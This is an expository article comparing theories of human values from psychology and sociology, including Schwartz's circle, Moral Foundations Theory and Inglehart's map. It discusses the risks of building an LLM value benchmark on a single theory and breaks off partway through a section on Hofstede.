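# Competing theories of human values, and the risks of building an AI value benchmark on one of them

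## What a theory of human values claims, and what a benchmark takes from it

A theory of human values is an attempt to describe what people consider important, from private ambitions to the ideals of a whole society. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and philosophers have produced such theories, and they disagree about what a value is, which values there are and how to measure them. Researchers have long used these theories to study people. They now also apply them to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, because people have begun to ask chatbots for advice on personal and moral questions.

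The usual tool for assessing an AI system's values is a value benchmark, a fixed set of test items and scoring rules that measures which values the system expresses or how well they match a target. A single-theory benchmark takes both its categories and its scoring from one value theory. Whether this design is sensible depends on how far any single theory can be relied on.

### Value, values and two kinds of claim

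*Polysemy of Values or Conflict of Interests* (2003) compares uses of the word "value" in fields from philosophy and economics to marketing and design, and concludes that the definition varies with every discipline. The ambiguity between the singular and the plural is easy to remove. Value, in the singular, is the worth or goodness that something has or that people think it has, such as the value of a painting or of an hour's rest. Values, in the plural, are the goals, standards or ideals that people or groups consider important, such as honesty or security. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports that most psychologists now keep the two apart and study values.

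Steinert distinguishes values from attitudes, traits and goals. An attitude is a judgment about a particular object, such as a new tax, whereas a value such as fairness applies across situations. Traits describe what a person is like, whereas values are what the person finds desirable, and people justify their actions by citing their values, rarely their traits. The psychologist Kurt Lewin also separated values from goals, because nobody finishes achieving fairness; people who value it let it guide the concrete goals they pursue. Most later psychologists do call values goals, but they mean broad, abstract ones. These distinctions matter when testing a chatbot. One that answers every question politely displays something like a trait, and its politeness alone is poor evidence that it ranks courtesy above candour.

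Claims about values are also either descriptive or normative. Descriptive claims are about what people do value. "Most people in this country put family before career" is one, and a good survey could show it to be false. Normative claims are about what is worth valuing or what someone ought to do, such as "People ought to put family before career." A survey alone can't settle that claim, because how things are doesn't by itself establish how they ought to be.

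### The four parts of a value theory

A value theory usually has four parts: a definition of values, a list of them, a structure that relates them to one another, and an instrument, meaning a questionnaire, survey or task that measures them. The psychologists Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport, whose work Steinert summarises, produced an early and simple example in 1931. They defined values as fundamental convictions about what is and is not important in life. They took their list from the German philosopher Eduard Spranger, who had described six orientations: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. For structure, they proposed only that each person is a mixture of the six, in which some outweigh others. Their instrument was a questionnaire that measured the relative strength of the six within one person, so a high religious score means that religion outranks that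 person's other concerns, not that the person is more religious than someone with a lower score.

Two psychologists may agree on a definition of values and draw up different lists, or agree on a list and disagree about which values conflict. Researchers can even build an instrument with hardly any definition of a value. The European Values Study has surveyed Europeans about religion, politics and family life since 1981, and for nearly all of that time critics have faulted it for never making clear what a value is. Its results are still informative about European opinion, but they are harder to use as evidence for or against any theory of values.

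### What a definitive theory would need

Anyone proposing that one theory of human values is right, and that everyone who measures values should use it, would first need a definition of "value" that the disciplines accept. Without one, it is unclear which theories a piece of evidence bears on. If a psychologist means a motivating goal and an economist means a preference that shows in what people buy, a finding about goals neither supports nor undermines the economist's account.

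It would also need a complete list, with every value people hold falling under one of its categories. Completeness is hard to demonstrate with a theory's own questionnaire, which measures only the values it includes. Agreement on the number of categories doesn't help much either. Vernon and Allport listed six values, and the much more recent functional theory of Valdiney Gouveia and colleagues also lists six, but the newer six (excitement, supra-personal, interactive, promotion, existence and normative values) categorize values quite differently.

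A theory can also make claims about the structure of values. If it holds that two values conflict, the conflict should appear in Lagos and Lima as well as in the city where a psychologist first observed it. People can still differ in their priorities, because each person can resolve the same conflict differently. The claim also has to specify whether the pattern holds among individuals or among country averages, because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

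A definitive theory would also have to make predictions. Scores on a values questionnaire should predict something outside it, or they may reflect only how people answer questionnaires. Voting is a standard test, and Steinert cites research finding that people vote for parties they expect to advance goals tied to their own values.

The last requirement, normative authority, applies only to some uses. A researcher who wants to know which values a chatbot expresses does not need it. But if a company trains a chatbot towards a certain profile of values and calls the result an improvement, it needs a reason to think that profile is worth having. A theory could meet every other requirement without providing that reason.

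### Constructs and construct validity

Unlike height, values cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses that comparison to explain that a construct is a theoretical quantity researchers have to infer from things they can observe, typically survey answers or behaviour in tests. How much a person cares about security is a construct, and so is how much care for security a chatbot expresses, if that is stable at all.

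Construct validity is the degree to which scores measure what their makers say they measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave it its classic formulation in 1955. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a later scheme from political science to AI and divide measurement into four levels: a broad concept with all its rival meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments, and the measurements. They complain that AI researchers often jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument, which hides the choice of definition from anyone who might object to it. One of their tests for a definition is whether it covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A definition that omits common slurs would miss part of that concept, while a measure that also counts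 merely hostile text would go beyond it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most of the benchmarks don't concern values, so these percentages don't apply directly to value benchmarks. But the review singles out alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people want, as a group whose target concepts often have contested definitions.

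Benchmarks with the same label may not measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used test of social bias ranked them more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation between two benchmarks has at least two possible explanations: one may be a bad measure, or both may be good measures of different things with the same name. For value benchmarks, the second explanation is plausible even before any testing, because theories of human values define values differently.

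### Five steps from a theory to a benchmark

The preprint *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the whole procedure. It compares 106 language models with human survey respondents.

1. Choose the categories. Zhang and colleagues took the ten value dimensions of Shalom Schwartz's theory, the most widely used one in psychology. A value dimension is one category or axis on which a theory scores people, societies or models.

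2. Write the items. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and turned each into a prompt with its own answer scale. Other designers start from real conversations. For a benchmark named Value Portrait, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper that compares instruments of this kind, the designers filtered about 1.1 million user queries and forum posts down to 104, and had a language model write five possible responses to each.

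3. Collect the answers. Zhang and colleagues put every question to every model in 625 different contexts and recorded how probable each point on the answer scale was, instead of taking a single reply. The form of the question matters a good deal here. *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for more careful value profiling, treats the question format and the scorer as part of what a test measures, and warns that recognising a value in a text is different from preferring it. A model may label a sentence correctly as an appeal to tradition and have no leaning towards tradition at all.

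4. Assign the answers to the categories. For each question Zhang and colleagues fixed a weight on each of the ten dimensions: +1 if the answer counts towards the dimension, −1 if it counts against, 0 if the question has no bearing on it.

5. Report a score, or a distance from a target. Zhang and colleagues report both: a profile of ten numbers for each model, and the distance between the model's answers and those of human groups.

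The arithmetic behind the profile is short. For a dimension *d*, a model's score is

$$v_d = \sum_{q=1}^{242} w_{q,d} \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\, \phi_d(a)$$

where *P(a | q)* is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, *φ* turns the answer into a number, and *w* is the weight. Suppose a question asks whether children should learn obedience, with "yes" worth 1 and "no" worth 0, and suppose the designers give it +1 on conformity and −1 on self-direction. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.7 then gains 0.7 on conformity and loses 0.7 on self-direction. The loss follows entirely from the designers' decision to read obedience as the enemy of independence. Had they set that weight to 0, the same answer would have left self-direction untouched.

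The distance should be read with the same care. Zhang and colleagues compare whole spreads of answers by combining the gap between two averages with the difference in how widely the answers scatter. The largest distance they found between any two national groups of people was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages. The result is striking, but it depends on the ten dimensions and one set of weights used, and Zhang and colleagues concede that scales designed for humans may miss features of a model's values that have no human counterpart. The distance is also purely descriptive, so treating a large one as a fault adds the normative claim that a model ought to resemble the people in the survey.

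This benchmark takes little from Schwartz's theory beyond its ten categories. The questions come from a different research programme, and Zhang and colleagues define human values as socially and culturally shaped principles, whereas Schwartz defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations. So evidence for Schwartz's theory, much of which researchers gathered with his own questionnaires, does not automatically support the benchmark's scores.

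The same survey can also be used to build a test without such categories. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid sorting people into ready-made groups. They rewrote 253 of the survey's questions as 929 statements, showed models a sample of the statements that a real respondent had chosen, and scored how well the models predicted that person's other choices. The leading models of 2024 were right 55% to 65% of the time. The score measures how well a model infers another person's values, not which values the model itself expresses.

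People seldom phrase their requests to a chatbot as survey questions. Someone might ask whether to leave a well-paid job to care for an ageing parent, without naming any values. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and philosophers will interpret that request differently, and a benchmark that scores the chatbot's reply by one theory runs two risks. The first is omission, where the reply expresses a value that the theory does not list, so the benchmark does not score it. The second is distortion, where the theory lists the value but its categories or scoring rules mismeasure how strongly the reply expresses it.

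## Values as personal goals: the theories in psychology

The broad goals that psychologists call values include safety, independence and the welfare of one's family. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) lists five features of values on which the literature largely agrees. Values are beliefs, they concern desirable ends or ways of behaving, they hold across situations, they guide how people choose and judge, and people order them by importance. By these criteria, safety and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

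How people rank their values matters a good deal for measurement. Nearly everyone approves of honesty, wealth and safety to some extent, so a list of what someone approves of reveals little about them. People differ more in what they put first when they can't have everything.

A norm is a rule, such as visiting one's parents on Sundays, that a group expects its members to follow in a certain kind of situation, and other people notice when someone breaks it. A value applies much more widely, and a person can hold it when nobody else does. Someone who cares about tradition will probably keep up the Sunday visits, but so will someone who only wants to avoid being gossiped about.

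Researchers usually measured values with survey questions about attitudes to religion, morality, politics or work, partly because they had no comprehensive theory of the motives behind the answers (European Social Survey, 2023). A person may support stricter border controls out of concern for safety, dislike of foreigners or loyalty to a party, and the answer alone doesn't reveal which. The European Social Survey's designers turned to Schwartz's theory for an account of these motives.

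### From Spranger's types to Rokeach's 36 values

The oldest of the psychologists' lists began as a classification of people. Spranger, whose six orientations Vernon and Allport borrowed, thought each orientation defined an ideal type of personality. The theoretical person wants above all to discover the truth, and the political person wants power. Vernon and Allport turned the types into scores because, as Steinert reports, they thought a person's values were the key to understanding the personality as a coherent whole. Six orientations make a coarse list, with no obvious place for safety or obedience, for example.

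The American psychologist Milton Rokeach made the list much longer. In 1973 he defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one state of affairs, is preferable to its opposite. He pictured personality as layers, with beliefs about oneself at the centre, values around them and attitudes further out. He held that values can influence attitudes but not the reverse. His survey has 18 terminal values, which are desirable end states such as salvation or a world at peace, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness or courage. Respondents rank each set by importance. Rokeach thought that all people hold the same 36 values and differ only in how they rank them.

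Rokeach's method of choosing his 36 values is a weak point. He collected a large number of value words from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from the vocabulary of personality traits, then cut them down to a set that overlapped as little as possible. Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker objected in 1993 that his criteria for the cuts were inadequate, and that two people ranking the same word may mean different things by it. Rokeach conceded that he could not yet claim the list was comprehensive or universally applicable.

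His list also has little structure. Rokeach suspected that some kinds of value oppose each other, such as personal and social ones, but a ranking of separate words doesn't explain why. His division into ends and ways of behaving also turned out to make little difference. Schwartz cites an experiment by Weishut in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values both as ends, phrased as nouns, and as ways of behaving, phrased as adjectives. They gave the two forms virtually the same importance.

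### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz kept Rokeach's idea that values are guiding principles and added an account of where they come from. People everywhere have to satisfy their needs as organisms, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. In his view, values express these requirements as conscious goals that people can talk about. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need for smooth dealings and lasting groups, since both suffer when people act on every impulse. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and the need for some independence from other people.

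Schwartz developed his list in stages. He and Wolfgang Bilsky found seven types of value in samples from Germany and Israel, then reported the same seven in samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values*. They also found an eighth, social power, in Hong Kong, the only place where they had studied it. By 1992 he had ten types, which he arranged in a circle. The table below lists them in order around the circle, so the last is next to the first.

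| Value | Goal | Motive it shares with the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Trust in one's own judgement, ease with diversity |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern for others beyond selfish interests |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often meets | Devotion to one's own group |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Putting social expectations before oneself |
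| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break social rules | Protection of order and harmony |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | Control over people and resources as a defence against threats |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Social superiority and esteem |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Satisfaction for oneself |
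| Hedonism | Pleasure | Desire for pleasant excitement |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Interest in novelty and mastery |

In Schwartz's drawing, which a table can't quite reproduce, tradition lies behind conformity, further from the centre, because Schwartz thinks both serve a single goal, subordinating oneself to what society expects. Benevolence therefore borders both conformity and tradition.

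The positions of values on the circle are based on the consequences of acting on them. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping people who need it, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Accepting inherited customs makes it harder to seek novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Helping a relative and behaving as the family expects usually go together, so benevolence and conformity are close on the circle. These are tendencies, and there are exceptions, such as a surgeon who becomes successful by helping people.

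Schwartz summarises the oppositions in two axes. The first contrasts openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The second contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

### How he tested it

The Schwartz Value Survey has 56 items, such as "wealth" and "honouring parents and elders", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), or −1 if they oppose it. Schwartz preferred ratings to Rokeach's rankings because they allow ties and let people reject a value altogether. With ratings, people also don't have to choose between values they may find impossible to compare, such as health and social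 order. But some people rate everything highly, so respondents begin by choosing their most and least important values, and researchers often subtract each person's average rating to leave only relative priorities.

A later instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, consists of brief descriptions of people and what they care about. Respondents say how similar each person is to themselves, so they never have to rate a value by name.

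The 1994 article reports results for the first of these questionnaires from 25,863 people, most of them teachers or students, in 97 samples from 44 countries. For each sample, Schwartz turned the correlations among the 56 items into a map. Two items lie close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. He then tried to divide the map into ten regions around a common centre. He counted a region as confirming a value if he had assigned at least 70% of the region's items to that value beforehand.

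The two axes appeared in almost all of the 97 samples, one in 96 and the other in 94. The ten values were less consistently separate. All ten had their own region in 29% of the samples, and in another 39% eight did while the other two shared one. Values that shared a region were usually neighbours, as one would expect on a circle. In 84% of the samples, every value had either its own region or a joint one with a neighbour.

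Only ten samples showed exactly the predicted order, although all but one came closer to it than a random order would. The match was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. The evidence is therefore strong for the broad oppositions but weaker for exactly these ten values. Whoever draws the boundaries on a map also has some discretion, even though at least two judges searched each map for groupings that Schwartz had not predicted.

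Changes in people's values over time also fit the circle. Steinert cites research in which security and tradition became more important to people under threat, and openness to change less important. Finnish students showed this pattern briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the global financial crisis, young Europeans similarly came to value security and tradition more and hedonism less.

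### The eleventh value

Schwartz also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, the goal of finding meaning in life. He doubted that it followed from the universal requirements from which he had derived the other ten, but he included items for it, such as inner harmony and a spiritual life. A separate spirituality region appeared in only 42% of the samples, even though he required only three of the five items to fall together. Where it appeared, it was almost always next to tradition or benevolence. He concluded that spirituality was not a reliable value type across cultures.

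This finding is weak evidence of how much spirituality matters to people. Schwartz wanted values that people in nearly every culture distinguish. People distinguished spirituality in only two samples out of five, so it doesn't meet that standard even if some people organise their whole lives around it. Of the spirituality items, "a spiritual life" fell most often among the benevolence items on the map, "inner harmony" among the universalism items and "devout" among the tradition items.

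He also looked for other missing values. In 19 samples, local researchers had added items from their own cultures, and nearly all fell in an existing region, such as chastity in tradition and cleverness in achievement. The exception was a group of four items on good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

Schwartz also found no substantial gaps on the maps, whereas gaps regularly appeared when he removed a whole group of related values. He took this as a sign, but not proof, that the list was complete. The check is better at finding a missing part of the circle than a missing value that has little to do with the circle's motives, because there is no reason to expect that omitting such a value would leave a gap.

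### Ten values or nineteen

The number ten matters less than its wide use in studies might suggest. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) recall that Schwartz called his division of the circle "arbitrary" in 1992. They also repeat a comparison between values and colours, which both shade into their neighbours. Anyone can tell red from yellow, but where red ends and orange begins is partly a convention.

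Schwartz and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values. They split self-direction, security, conformity, benevolence and power into two values each and universalism into three, and left stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition whole. They also added humility and face, which means protecting one's public image.

Security is the clearest case for these divisions, because it had covered both one's own safety and the stability of society. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany found that people who cared more about a stable society were more likely to expect harm from immigration, while concern for personal safety made no difference. Combining the two concerns in a single security score hides this result. Humility had been part of tradition only because the questionnaire counted items such as "accepting my portion in life" towards tradition, although the definition of tradition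 never mentioned modesty.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries, using 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. The full set of portraits did not fit the model well enough on one standard measure, so they dropped nine and reassigned another. In 80% of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values then had their own regions.

But benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of the predicted order in all 15 samples, except for the tolerance part of universalism in three of them. The same reversal had occurred in about half of the earlier samples that used the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Universalism may therefore lie closer to tradition and conformity than the table above suggests, at least on that type of questionnaire. The 15 samples were also convenience samples with many students, and none came from Africa, East Asia or Latin America.

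Schwartz and colleagues say that researchers can combine the 19 values into the original ten, into the four groups at the ends of the axes, or into only two. The right number depends on the purpose. A study of immigration needs to separate the two kinds of security, whereas four groups may be enough for comparing broad outlooks.

### The ageing parent on the circle

Schwartz's theory gives a good description of the conflict facing someone who wonders whether to leave a well-paid job to care for an ageing parent. The salary falls under power, which includes wealth, and the career under achievement. Caring for the parent falls under benevolence, on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle of values.

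A sense of duty to the parent, by contrast, falls under "honouring parents and elders", which Schwartz counts as conformity. That value fell into the conformity region in 93% of his samples, along with politeness and obedience. Family security, which might be a reason to keep the job and pay a carer, counts as security.

Two replies can therefore recommend the same thing but express different values. "She looked after you, and now it's your turn" appeals mainly to conformity, while "You'd both enjoy the time together" appeals more to benevolence. People who care about honouring their parents do tend to care about obedience too, which is evidence for classing both under conformity. But someone who regards devotion to parents as the core of a good life may not see it as a matter of restraining impulses that might upset others.

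### Gouveia's two needs and three kinds of goal

Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory has six values. Gouveia, Milfont and colleagues, in *Guiding Actions and Expressing Needs*, derive them from two functions that they take values to have in every culture, guiding action and expressing needs. The goals that guide action can be personal, social or central (serving both the person and the group). The needs are either survival needs, such as food and health, or thriving needs, such as intellectual and emotional stimulation. Each combination of a kind of goal and a kind of need gives one value.

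| | Personal goals | Central goals | Social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving needs | Excitement (pleasure) | Supra-personal (beauty, knowledge) | Interactive (belonging) |
| Survival needs | Promotion (success) | Existence (health, safety) | Normative (social order) |

This theory has six values because it combines each of two needs with each of three kinds of goal. A seventh would require another need or another kind of goal. This is tidier than a circle of values that researchers can divide wherever it suits them, but that is an advantage only if these are the right distinctions to start from.

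In 2014 Gouveia, Taciano Milfont and Valeschka Guerra presented the theory as an improvement on the dominant ones, Schwartz's in particular. Schwartz answered in *Functional theories of human values* (2014) that their criticisms of his theory were unwarranted. He argued that a continuum of motives is central to an economical theory of values. He also pointed out where the two theories overlap and what he thought theirs lacked, and suggested that they improve it by drawing on his. Gouveia and his co-authors called their reply "From intentional overlook to first acknowledgement", which implies that Schwartz had deliberately ignored them.

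The overlap between these theories is unsurprising. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018), which tests several of them against each other, traces their development from Spranger through Vernon, Allport, Rokeach and Schwartz to Gouveia, with each model building partly on earlier ones.

The functional theory has had much less testing across countries than Schwartz's. In *A cross-cultural investigation of the Functional Theory of Human Values*, Vilar (2020) notes that most of the research came from Brazil and adds data from 20 countries. The six values appeared in the expected arrangement when he mapped the items, and a stricter statistical test gave what he calls promising results. He also found that older people place more importance on values focused on other people and less on values focused on the self.

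### Theories of moral concern

Moral Foundations Theory is narrower than these theories. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed it in the 2000s to explain why people disagree about right and wrong, so it has no category for ambition or pleasure. They proposed that evolution has prepared people to respond to a few kinds of moral situation, and that cultures build their different moralities on these shared foundations.

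Moral foundations theory originally had five foundations. Care concerns suffering, fairness concerns cheating, loyalty concerns betrayal of the group, authority concerns disrespect, and sanctity concerns degradation and impurity. The theory's best-known finding is from 2009, when Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals relied mainly on care and fairness in moral judgment, while conservatives gave the five more equal weight.

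Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised the list in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society most psychology subjects have come from. The revision replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality, much as security was divided into two values. One person may think it fair to pay all workers the same, and another may think it fair to pay them by what they contribute. Both would have scored highly on the original fairness foundation. Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire for the six foundations and tested it in many countries.

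Oliver Scott Curry objects that the foundations don't follow from any general principle. His rival theory, morality-as-cooperation, starts from the principle that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, distinguishes several such problems, and Curry derives seven kinds of moral behaviour from them: helping one's family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

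In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for these seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. Not all seven were documented in every society, but where the records included a moral judgment of such behaviour, it was almost always favourable. This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but it doesn't show that morality consists only of cooperation. Rules about purity in food and sex are an obvious test case, because Haidt and his colleagues treat sanctity as a separate moral foundation and Curry does not.

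Curry's theory has a separate category for duty to family, which covers the ageing parent, while under Moral Foundations Theory that duty has to count as care, loyalty or respect for authority. Neither theory has a category for the career, so a test based on either would measure only part of what the person is weighing.

### Starting from a language's own words

Schwartz chose his items to represent goals he had worked out beforehand. Lexical researchers start from the words a language already has for values. They ask speakers how important each value is and look for groupings in the answers. They assume that a community will have words for whatever matters to it.

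In 2016, Boele De Raad and colleagues extended this approach from single countries to a comparison of three. They wanted to cover the values unique to each country and to find a structure that all three share, and argued that their method could avoid problems with Schwartz's. Schwartz largely dismissed these problems in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) replied to each of his points in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* and defended the lexical approach as a way of covering the whole domain of values.

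Earlier lexical work on Dutch and Spanish produced circles that differ from Schwartz's, but in 2016 Borg, Dobewall and Aavik found his circle with an Estonian inventory based on the lexical approach. This is useful support for Schwartz because his theory had no part in selecting the items.

Vocabulary is an imperfect guide to a people's values. A language may have six words for courage and none for a value that its speakers need a whole sentence to explain, so a researcher who counts words will give courage too much weight and miss the other value.

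### Comparing scores across countries

Before comparing the values of two countries, researchers need to know whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in both. Schwartz found that 44 of his 56 items fell into the expected region in at least 75% of the samples. He recommended comparing nations only on items with a stable meaning, and named "healthy", "self-respect" and "detachment" among those whose meaning varied. Schwartz and colleagues later reported that in 45% of 255 samples the health item was far from the security items it supposedly belongs with.

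Statisticians distinguish three levels of comparability. The lowest requires only that the same items belong together in each country. The second also requires each item to be equally closely related to its value everywhere, which lets researchers compare how values relate to other things, such as voting. The third, which researchers need to compare averages, also requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers whichever country they live in. A translation that makes one portrait sound more admirable would violate this condition, because it would raise a country's average even if its people cared no more about the value.

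Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested the short form of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the European Social Survey uses, with data from 20 countries. They reported in 2008 that its 21 items could not separate all ten values, so they had to merge three pairs of neighbouring values, which left seven. These seven met the condition for comparing relationships, but not the condition for comparing averages across all 20 countries. Researchers could therefore use the data to test whether valuing security is more strongly linked to opposing immigration in Portugal than in Sweden, but not to establish that the Portuguese value security more than the Swedes do.

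Vilar reports better results for Gouveia's theory in 20 countries, but used newer methods that tolerate small differences between countries instead of requiring exact equality. This less demanding standard may explain some or all of the difference in results, so the comparison doesn't show that Gouveia's questionnaire measures values more consistently across countries.

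## Values as shared standards: sociology and anthropology

In a country that prizes punctuality, someone who doesn't care about it is still expected to be on time. A psychologist would say that punctuality isn't one of this person's values. Sociologists and anthropologists are often more interested in the standard that everyone else applies. In their view, values belong to a group, roughly as a language does, so a value can persist even if one member rejects it.

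The American sociologist Talcott Parsons wrote that a value is part of a shared system of symbols and "serves as a criterion or standard for selection" among the options a situation leaves open. Swidler (1986) quotes this definition and attacks it in *Culture in Action*. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value in 1951 as a conception of the desirable, held by a person or a group, that influences how they choose what to do. People can desire something without considering it desirable. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but think it would be better not to want one. Kluckhohn added that a value can be implicit. Steinert (2023), in *Interdisciplinary Value Theory*, concludes from this that researchers often have to infer a society's values from its members' behavior, because the members can't put them into words.

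### Holding a society together, or dividing it

Parsons wanted to know why societies are as orderly as they are, given that people have their own interests. He argued that members internalise a small set of core values, which motivate them and support the norms that keep order. He thought ancient Greek society centred on the city-state and medieval society on the church.

Most of what people do is only indirectly connected to core values. Parsons gave the example of a coal miner, whose work may keep the railways running without him thinking about railways. Parsons argued that institutions, meaning rules about which ends people may pursue and by what means, connect such actions to core values. People follow these rules because they accept the rules' moral authority, or because they want esteem and fear punishment. Two miners may therefore behave identically even though only one of them holds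 the value behind the rule. Critics replied that societies are less stable than Parsons supposed and that his claims were too abstract to check.

Max Weber, the German sociologist whose work Parsons helped to translate, expected more conflict. He divided modern Western life into seven spheres (religion, family, politics, the economy, science, art and erotic love), each with its own ultimate value. Science aims at truth and the economy at financial gain, and Weber thought no rational argument could settle which should come first. People can share both standards and still come into conflict over them, as when a scientist's sponsor wants to suppress an unprofitable result.

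### A few problems that every society has to solve

Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck tried to make the values of different societies comparable. In 1961 they proposed that every society faces the same few problems, that each problem has only a few possible solutions, and that societies differ in which solutions they prefer.

| Problem | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What is human nature like? | Good, evil, or a mixture |
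| How should people relate to nature? | Submit to it, live in harmony with it, or master it |
| Which time matters most? | Past, present, or future |
| What is activity for? | Expressing oneself, growing, or achieving |
| How should people relate to one another? | By rank, as equals who seek consensus, or as independent individuals |

Every answer has supporters in every society, so societies differ in how they rank the answers. A society's value orientation is its whole set of rankings. The three answers to each problem can be ranked in six ways, so five problems allow 6⁵ = 7,776 orientations even without ties. More specific customs follow from the orientation. A society that ranks the past first will tend to uphold tradition and respect its elders highly, and its norms for treating them will reflect this.

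The table mixes beliefs about the world with ideals. Two villages may care equally about protecting their homes from floods, but only one builds a dam, because the other's people believe nature can't be mastered. A researcher who records this as a difference in values is partly recording a difference in factual belief. Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck deliberately included both beliefs and ideals in an orientation.

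The list of problems may not be complete. Steinert mentions two proposed additions, the roles of men and women and the relation between the individual and the state. Surveys based on the theory can also leave much of it out. According to *Values in psychological network systems compared across groups* (Stanciu, 2024), Germany's largest household panel took its values questions from Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck but asked people to rate statements rather than rank answers. The resulting questions measure success, family and altruism, which relate to only two of the original problems.

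### Inglehart's line and Klages's three dimensions

In the 1970s, the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people give priority to whatever was scarce while they were growing up. Those who grew up with war or hunger put economic and physical security first, which he called materialist values. Those who grew up safe and well fed care more about freedom, self-expression and the quality of life, which he called postmaterialist values. As a country grows richer, its priorities therefore change gradually, mostly because younger generations replace older ones.

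His best-known measure asks people to choose the two most important of four national aims: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. People who choose the first two count as materialists, those who choose the last two as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed.

Steinert cites several studies that support the theory. In one, Masaki Taniguchi found that the values in Japanese newspaper editorials from 1945 to 2000 changed during phases of economic development. Editorials are good evidence of the standards people appeal to in public, though their readers may have had different priorities in private.

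The German sociologist Helmut Klages objected to placing everyone on a single line. He proposed three dimensions that vary independently: duty and convention, self-actualisation and creativity, and hedonism and power. Someone who cares a great deal about both duty and self-fulfilment falls somewhere in the middle of a single line, next to someone who cares about neither. Klages put the first person among the "realists", who score high on all three dimensions, and the second among the "resigned", who score low on all three.

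Part of this disagreement comes from the questionnaires, which differ in much the same way as Rokeach's rankings and Schwartz's ratings. Inglehart made respondents choose between aims, while Klages had his rate each statement separately. So a country could well become more postmaterialist on Inglehart's measure while its people care about duty as much as before.

### The map of the World Values Survey

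Inglehart also started the World Values Survey in the 1980s, and it now covers almost 100 countries. Its best-known product is a map that places countries on two axes, and researchers have begun to place AI models on it too. One axis goes from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries are closer to the traditional end if their people tend to say that God is important in their lives, that children should learn obedience, and that they are very proud of their nation. The other axis goes from survival to self-expression values and is based on Inglehart's four aims and questions about trusting strangers, accepting homosexuality and signing petitions.

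Sweden is near the secular end of one axis and the self-expression end of the other. The United States is also high on self-expression but much more traditional. Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported in 2000 that countries tend to move along the axes as they develop, but that historically Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox countries still form recognisable groups.

The survival axis also uses a question about how happy people are. Being happy isn't a value under any of the definitions above, since it is different from regarding happiness as desirable. The question is included because its answers correlate with answers to the other questions across countries. The axis is therefore a useful summary of how societies differ, but a poor guide to what "value" means.

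### Why a pattern among countries may not hold among persons

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared countries using surveys of IBM employees from the late 1960s and early 1970s. He first identified four dimensions: how far people accept unequal power, how individualist they are, how much they prize competition over care, and how uneasy uncertainty makes them. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence. He argued that because all the respondents worked for one company, differences between them reflected their countries. Critics doubted that IBM's employees were typical of their countries.

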